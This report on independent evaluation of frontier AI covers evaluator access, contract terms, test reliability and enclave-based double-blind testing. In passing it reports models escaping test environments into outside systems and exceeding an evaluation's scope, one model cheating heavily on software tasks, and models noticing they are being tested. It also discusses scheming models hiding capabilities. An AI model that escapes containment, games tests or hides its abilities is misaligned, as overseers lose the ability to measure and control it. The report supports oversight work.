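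The three researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. There was also too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

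OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said that they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also disclosed that the fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

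That admission is probably the most useful published statement about bargaining power in this field. METR takes no money from developers, which is the usual remedy for a compromised auditor, but it was still under pressure because OpenAI could have refused the visit. The researchers had no right to a second day or a complete set of transcripts, and they got both by asking. If an overseer could require an investigation, developers would be less able to refuse one, and investigators would have less reason to soften their tone.

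OpenAI also deserves some credit. It voluntarily extended the visit twice, and the gaps in the data are publicly known because it let the investigators describe them.

### The promises and the fight over publication

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. He also wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, and within days the company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

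OpenAI's more detailed position followed on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and to test, among other things, whether its safeguards prevent a model from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A week later, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator.

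In private, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

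Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

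OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting secrets is real, but it may not protect the verifier much. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if a training method gives a model a dangerous ability, a company that redacts the method as a trade secret also removes evidence of the risk.

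A second problem with the proposed ban on working at two companies at once is that, although it protects secrets, it would leave each evaluator dependent on a single developer. Koivula and Tlaie instead want assessors to rotate away from a developer after a set period. Few groups have the skills, so a strict ban might also leave some developers without a suitable evaluator. A ban on sharing information between engagements, with separate teams inside each evaluator, would have smaller drawbacks.

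### The dismissal of three researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and all three were closely involved with the resulting report, according to the newsletter thezvi.

OpenAI's explanation, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), was that Balesni and Korbak had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Both said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and some feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI rejected this and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

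The three had also written to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to suspend development of models that would be harder for people to monitor. According to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage, OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle.

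Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and the two accounts may describe the same events. An employee who helps an investigator will almost inevitably handle sensitive company information, and the company and the employee can sincerely disagree about whether a message was a breach or part of the job. Whichever side is right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will be more careful about what they tell the next verifiers, unless they have a written rule on what they may share.

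### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table gives the main terms, drawn from Transluce's announcement, statements by Apollo and OpenAI that thezvi quotes, and press reports.

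| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Subject | Apollo: whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Team and length | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
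| Access | Apollo: selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. METR: saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run. Transluce: a handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| Approval of assessors | Transluce: OpenAI reviews each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
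| Access to employees | Apollo: employees on an approved list; if anyone else makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Redaction | Apollo: OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
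| Company attestation | Apollo: it may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently; it may report a refusal to confirm |
| Escalation | Transluce: first OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; Transluce may also go to the committee directly |
| Barred from publication | Transluce: any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally |

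Apollo and Transluce may both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI granted and which it declined, and the board committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. METR has more freedom, as it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.

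The four agreements cover alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards, not whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They are still useful precedents, because a threshold check would need clauses on the same subjects. But Transluce's limit on disclosing findings about internal models would suit a threshold check poorly. OpenAI's Critical level applies to unreleased models too, and a verifier bound by that limit could tell the board's committee, but not the public, that an internal model had reached it.

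### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most specific criticisms, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees can show evaluators what they are missing. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly.

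Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves many of the people who will assess it, chooses which staff they can speak to, and has given each group different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi called the four groups good choices and welcomed the pilots, but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

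OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

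The critics are right on the central question. Altman promised access comparable to an employee's, and Transluce itself says it does not have that. Some of the individual complaints are weaker. Any company would screen visitors before showing them its most valuable secrets, and different studies need different data. The approved list of employees seems the most damaging restriction, because the employee with the most worrying information may not be on it. A nervous employee is unlikely to speak after learning that the evaluator must involve the company first.

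OpenAI's point about standards is fair as far as it goes, but the September letter and AEF-1 had already offered a starting point.

### What Anthropic has agreed

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty is larger and promises more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators are to watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, speak directly to employees, and verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. thezvi found this last task missing at OpenAI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Neither investment is a fee for the evaluation.

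But the announcement is a statement of intent, and Anthropic said many details were unsettled, including what evaluators would see and how they would report. It isn't clear, for example, whether Faculty counts as one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic reserves the right to approve. If it does, Faculty would have the least freedom to publish of any evaluator, despite having the broadest access.

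The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name further evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. Anthropic has also been in talks with METR about embedded work at METR's own expense. By October, METR was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Comparing METR's terms with Faculty's, once both are public, would show how much the choice of verifier affects the contract.

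### Clauses to settle before the work starts

A verifier has the most leverage before signing, while the developer still wants the announcement. Each clause below addresses a problem that arose in 2026 or one that a threshold check would add.

1. **Claim.** The contract quotes the exact claim under test and identifies the model version. Both sides must agree in writing to any change.
2. **Access.** It lists the models, records and tools that the verifier will receive, with dates. The verifier may publish a list of the requests that the developer refused.
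3. **Completeness.** A named executive confirms that the records are complete, or says what is missing. The METR and Redwood team had to discover the gaps for themselves.
4. **Time.** Late data extends the work by the same number of days.
5. **Assessors.** The developer may reject an individual only on listed grounds, such as security or a conflict of interest, and must give the reason in writing.
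6. **Employees.** Any employee may speak to the verifier in confidence. The developer states in advance what employees may share and promises not to punish them for sharing it.
7. **Attestation.** The developer confirms or denies informal information within a fixed number of days. The verifier may report silence as a refusal.
8. **Redaction.** The contract lists the permitted grounds, sets a deadline and names someone outside the company to settle disputes. The verifier always keeps the right to publish a redaction statement, which tells readers whether anything removed mattered to the conclusions.
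9. **Unreleased models.** If the verifier may not publish a finding about an internal model, it may still take the finding to a named overseer outside the company.
10. **Money.** The parties fix any fee in advance, and the developer pays it whatever the result. The verifier discloses its other business with the developer, along with shares, donors and recent jobs.
11. **Later work.** Any cooling-off period covers named individuals, so that the whole organisation can still work for other developers.
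12. **Accidents.** The parties agree when to stop a test and whom to tell. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber evaluation, which had begun nine days earlier.
13. **Ending early.** If either side ends the work, the verifier may say so publicly and publish what it has established, subject to the same rules on redaction.

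## How much access a reliable test needs

The access clause in a verifier's contract largely determines which mistakes the verifier can avoid. In a false negative, the test misses that a model has crossed the capability threshold, which can lead the developer to release a dangerous model with weak precautions. In a false positive, the test wrongly indicates that a model has crossed the threshold, which costs the developer money and causes delay. More access helps reduce both errors but also exposes more sensitive details to more people.

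Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that a developer can grant or withhold: use of the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. (These are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels.)

### The three access levels

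Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 ("black-box") | AL2 ("grey-box") | AL3 ("white-box") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning text, saved versions from training, a version without trained refusals, filters that the verifier can switch off | Further training on the verifier's own data, control over how the model chooses each word, the probability of each word, the filters' responses | The model's internal activity, training towards any goal the verifier sets, direct use of the filters |
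| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, the developer's statements about its own results, how well the filters perform | A detailed description of the developer's test methods, the settings of the released product | Full internal reports and transcripts, the make-up of the training data, the filters' exact cut-offs |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
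| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | A significant jump in capability | A large jump, where the release decision depends on the result |

AL1 removes the false negatives that refusals and filters cause. The verifier must still think of the right prompts, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

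With AL2, the verifier can train the model a little further and test what it can then do. This gives a better upper limit on what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer with a service that allows further training. Word probabilities also reduce the risk that chance makes the model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. A verifier who asks it ten times could easily see one success or five, but one who can read the probabilities gets the 30% directly. This works well for short answers but is less useful for a long cyberattack, where success depends on thousands of choices.

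AL3 lets a verifier examine or alter the model's internal activity, which may reveal abilities that no prompt brings out. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for moving toward this kind of access, on the grounds that black-box tests give only a preliminary view of a model's safety.

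Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They also warn that one form of access can't fully replace another. A verifier who has all the training data but can't look inside the model may still miss a backdoor, and one who has only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, however, because the verifier needs fewer samples to reach a firm result.

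The labels aren't yet standard. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) borrow the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defence think tank RUSI, but move raw reasoning text from AL1 to AL2. A contract that promises only "AL2 access" is therefore ambiguous.

### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much a better test can change the meaning of a clean result. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 models in a certain position have crossed a threshold, and that the test raises a false alarm for 5% of the 800 that haven't. The test correctly gives the other 760 a clean result.

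If the test catches 70% of crossings, it misses 60 of the 200. There are then 820 clean results, of which 60 are wrong, so a model with a clean result still has about a 7% chance of having crossed. If deeper access raises the catch rate to 95%, the test misses only 10, and the chance falls to 10 in 770, or about 1%. In general, with a prior chance *p*, a catch rate *s* and a false alarm rate *f*:

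> chance of a crossing after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The stronger test makes much less difference to how often an alarm is genuine. With the stronger test, 83% of alarms are genuine, compared with 78% with the weaker one. To make alarms more trustworthy, the verifier has to reduce the false alarm rate, for example by allowing time to repeat surprising results.

The starting estimate also matters. If experts put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 50%, a clean result from the 70% test lowers it to 24%, and one from the 95% test lowers it to 5%. Access is therefore most valuable for models near the threshold.

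A second test helps only if it can detect a crossing that the first one missed. Clean results from two independent tests that each catch 70% of crossings would reduce the original 20% probability of a crossing to about 2%. But if both tests would miss a crossing for the same reason, such as the model refusing to answer, the probability stays close to the 7% that remained after the first test.

Nobody knows the real catch rates. Measuring them would take a collection of models whose true abilities somebody had already established.

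### Refusals, raw reasoning and the developer's own results

Refusals can make a capability test unreliable, as SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found in April 2026. OpenAI gave it two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with the external filters off, but the models still had their trained refusals. The version SecureBio tested on a set of protein-design tasks refused so often that it was hard to conclude much from the remaining answers.

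SecureBio's partial remedy is to score only the questions a model answers. On its test about dangerous human pathogens, this method ranked Opus 4, an older model, above GPT-5.5, although Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been unusually easy. Counting every refusal as a failure can also mislead, because some of GPT-5.5's responses contained a refusal followed by much of the answer.

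Two months later, OpenAI provided a model better suited to testing. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had access to both the version intended for launch and a "railfree" version, OpenAI's term for a model with its safeguards off. One task involved getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The launch version refused outright. The railfree version scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, though the method it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A verifier with only the launch version would have learned that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not how capable the model was without them.

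The raw reasoning text a model writes before it answers can show whether it failed because it didn't know how to do the task, decided not to help, or deliberately did badly. It can also show that the model reached a correct answer by cheating. The text is less useful if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look more acceptable, so the verifier should ask about such training.

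If the developer got a higher score than the verifier on the same test, the verifier probably hasn't brought out the model's full ability, so it helps to have the developer's results for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repetition can reveal programming errors, or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt. The Forum also recommends reviewing whether a test measures the right thing.

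Reviewing evidence is sometimes the only practical option. In one study of worst-case risks, OpenAI judged that outsiders would learn little by running their own tests, and asked them to examine its methods and evidence instead. The reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision, and OpenAI then addressed them. But a reviewer who only reads documents can't find a fault that appears only when somebody runs the test.

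### Four days with Astra

Outside evaluators often get less time than even AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues note that those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. For OpenAI's Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days, cut down its plans to fit, and then received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

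The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives rough durations for different kinds of tests. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some tailored human work take another week or two. Full testing by experts, possibly including trials with human participants, takes several weeks. Four days is therefore enough for automated tests but little else, and far too short for a trial in which novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

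A longer evaluation takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. One solution is to give evaluators an earlier version of the model, but then somebody has to show that the released version is similar enough for the result to apply.

### Why tests understate and overstate ability

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a false negative. To elicit more from models, the AI Security Institute tries different prompts and settings, trains the models further, gets around their safeguards, and builds software that gives them tools and lets them check their own work. In 2024 it said it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could elicit as much as a determined attacker could.

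A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that this awareness is making it impossible to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. If he is right, weak elicitation is probably the more common problem, though that could change as models improve.

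The choice of tasks can hide a model's ability. If the tasks are too easy, a strong model and a far stronger one both score near the top. A test with too few tasks may miss the area where the model excels. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so failure in one area was weak evidence about ability in the others.

When a score overstates what a model can do, the cause is often that the test differs from the real job. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but SecureBio's biologists found it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. A score will also be too high if the model has memorised the answers, or if evaluators tune their prompts and tools on the tasks they later test it with. The AI Security Institute keeps two separate sets of tasks for this reason.

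Cheating can distort a score in either direction, depending on how the evaluators count it.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a railfree version and the raw reasoning text, all through an online interface. It also supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The access to the model itself is roughly AL1.

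METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The test result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
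| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

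METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

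That conclusion may well be correct, but a successful measurement would have been stronger evidence. METR had to rely partly on the developer's own figures for the claim it was checking. Deeper access to the model's internals might not have helped much. METR probably needed more long tasks without exploitable faults, and time to rerun the attempts that went wrong.

The terms also limited what readers could conclude. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

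### The security cost of deeper access

Even AL1 carries some risk, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation. At AL2, word probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, and a verifier's notes on defeating the filters would help an attacker. At AL3, a skilled intruder might reconstruct some of the weights. A dishonest verifier could also use a model with its safeguards off to plan a cyberattack.

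Hurel and colleagues rate these risks by type of access. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Asking questions and seeing test results are among the least dangerous. The ratings, which they call indicative, came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that Google supported the project.

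One of its real examples is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which involved no sophisticated attack. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

A structured interface would have prevented that leak. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the verifier sends requests to train the model further or read selected parts of its internal activity. For more sensitive work, the verifier can use the developer's machines on site, with every action logged and no way to export files. The developer can also screen people, reserve some material for those with security clearance, and issue accounts that expire automatically. Secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer that even its owner can't read, can protect both sides' secrets.

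Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes diffuse secrets from concentrated ones. Training data is diffuse because a rival would need a great deal of it, so a limit on how much data can leave the building protects it fairly well. A clever training method is concentrated because a person could explain it in a few sentences, and computer controls can't make a verifier forget it.

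Protecting concentrated secrets therefore depends mostly on legal promises and on choosing trustworthy people. Hurel and colleagues list non-compete clauses in addition to confidentiality agreements. A cooling-off period, during which a person may not work on a rival's models, has a similar purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need. That is a sensible starting point, but assessors often can't know what they need until they have seen something odd.

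### Looking back through the training run

Apollo argues that tests of the finished model, however deep, may come too late. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend and hides its intentions or capabilities. A threshold test could miss a dangerous ability that the model hid. Apollo thinks a finished model could escape detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. Signs of the problem might have been visible partway through training and then disappeared.

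A training-run assessment looks for those signs. Apollo describes three tiers:

- In checkpoint evaluations, the verifier tests versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests on the verifier's behalf, or let the verifier question the saved versions directly and follow up on what it finds.
- In data inspections, the verifier examines what the model learned from: example answers, practice tasks, the system that rewarded good attempts, and records of the attempts themselves. This can show whether training rewarded bad behaviour, which a separate test can't establish.
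- In process reviews, the developer shares a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded. If it repeatedly trained away alarming reasoning text, the final model might look clean because it had learned to write acceptable reasoning.

Data inspections expose the most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two consecutive versions of a model that behave very differently. Or the verifier could write instructions for an automated grader, which the developer would run on the data. Apollo expects process reviews to be easier to arrange, but concedes that nobody yet knows how much corrective training is too much.

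Some early evidence comes from Apollo's own work on saved versions of OpenAI's o3. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a test in which the versions faced a scenario about breaking a promise, where the grader and the developer wanted different things. A late version sided with the grader 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one, so behaviour can change a great deal within one training run. But because this tendency grew, a test of the late version would have found it. The result doesn't show that dangerous tendencies appear during training and then become hidden, and Apollo says it is very uncertain how often that would happen. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in demand for them.

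There is still a good reason to give outside investigators access to information about training. According to MINT Research, OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. METR and Redwood couldn't check that account because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

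For a capability threshold, checkpoint evaluations probably give a verifier the most information relative to the sensitive details they expose. A verifier who saw a model's virology score rise steadily through training and then fall sharply near the end would have good reason to ask why. These evaluations can also run during training, so they needn't delay the release.

### When a result expires

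A clean result applies to a particular model with particular tools at a particular time. The AI Security Institute's suggestions for when to test again amount to a list of events that should end its validity:

- The developer trains the model further or replaces it with a new checkpoint. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on the one that it understood to represent the launch version. A fingerprint in the original claim would show whether the released model is the same.
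- The model gets new tools or features, such as web search, connections to other software, a longer working memory or a service that lets customers train it.
- Somebody outside the company finds a better way to use the model or to get past its safeguards. The weights may be exactly the same, but the old test no longer represents what an attacker could do.

A finding that a model has a dangerous ability stays valid longer than a finding that it doesn't. If a sound test shows that a set of weights has the ability, later inventions won't remove it from those weights. If the developer claims to have removed it through further training, that claim is about a new model, which the verifier has to test again.

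Repeating the whole evaluation after every small change would be impractical. The AI Security Institute runs quick automated tests first and follows up with more thorough ones if the results are concerning. It acknowledges that nobody knows how well the quick tests predict the results of the thorough ones. Charnock and colleagues would likewise accept AL1 for a minor update. Many minor updates can add up to a major one, so the verifier should compare each new version with the last one that was fully evaluated, not just with its immediate predecessor.

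## Testing without either side seeing the other's secrets

A developer will rarely give a verifier its model weights, and a verifier with unpublished questions has good reason to keep them from the developer. Normally, one side has to reveal its secrets to the other. If the verifier uses the developer's ordinary online interface, the questions arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to keep a test secret.

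The usual compromise is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep the questions. Even a developer that means to keep this promise could break it by accident. One wrong software flag at Anthropic went unnoticed for eleven months, and a similar mistake could copy a verifier's questions into the training data for the next model. Leaked questions raise the score on an ordinary benchmark, but in a threshold check the developer may prefer a low score and could train the model to do badly on any questions it knew.

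Some simpler arrangements solve part of the problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, demonstrated one where an outsider writes test code using made-up data, and the developer reviews the code and runs it on the real data. This protects the developer's secrets, but the developer sees the outsider's code and could run something else. The two sides could instead use a laboratory, which works well as long as they both trust it. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets it keeps out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme began with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

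### How hardware attestation works

Chip makers designed secure enclaves for customers who don't trust the cloud company whose computers they rent. The company might read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results.

The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An engineer who pulled out the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

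To show which program is running, the chip produces a signed statement called an attestation. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
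2. As the enclave starts, the machine computes a hash of each layer of software before that layer takes control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number and the fingerprints, so the cloud company can't reuse an old statement.
4. The statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The customer uses it to encrypt data so that only this enclave can read it.
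5. The customer compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only if they all match.

A fingerprint is of little use unless the customer knows what the software does. Its developers should publish the source code and make sure that everyone who builds the program from it gets an identical file, with the same fingerprint. Then one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch. Customers still have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers, inside the processor, because those are closed.

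The software also has to be harmless, because an enclave's attestation will be valid even if the program it runs emails the customer's data to a stranger. Enclave software therefore usually leaves out remote login and most ways of sending messages.

### Protecting two secrets at once

A threshold test involves two parties, each with something to hide from the other. Trask and colleagues explain the basic idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They write a short program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Either of them can start it in an enclave. Both check the attestation, then send in their balances.

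In a test of a model, the developer's weights and the verifier's questions take the place of the bank balances. One party rents and starts the enclave, but its only special power over the enclave is the ability to switch it off. Both check the attestation. If their programs have to fit together closely, they first exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to practise on. Each then sends its code and secrets into the enclave through an encrypted connection. The enclave runs the code only after both parties have reviewed and approved it. The result goes to whichever party they agreed on beforehand.

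The millionaires could read the whole program, but a developer's code for running its model may be a trade secret, and so may a verifier's code for scoring the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. Software checks the hidden parts against the list, so the verifier knows that the developer's hidden code can't send the test questions out of the enclave, even without knowing how that code works.

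Even with the list, hidden code could in principle encode some of the questions in the result, so it matters a good deal who receives the result.

### The Gemini test of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google and four partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had introduced as the fastest and cheapest in its family, so "frontier-class" somewhat overstates its capability. It ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, and an Intel processor that encrypts memory. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handled the submissions and approvals.

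The verifier was AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. Its prompts came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. Those prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, aimed at harmful content in Singapore's context.

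According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither verifier could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. MINT Research says AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

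The public therefore learned that the procedure works, but nothing about how safe Gemini is. AVERI's private report also points to a limit of any such arrangement, which is that telling the developer enough about a failure to fix it reveals something about the questions. A verifier can reduce this leak by describing types of failure without giving the questions' wording, or by retiring the questions it describes.

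### The 2024 trial, and where the time went

OpenMined had tried a smaller version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's weights and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. No real secret was at risk, so the trial couldn't show whether either organisation would trust the system with one.

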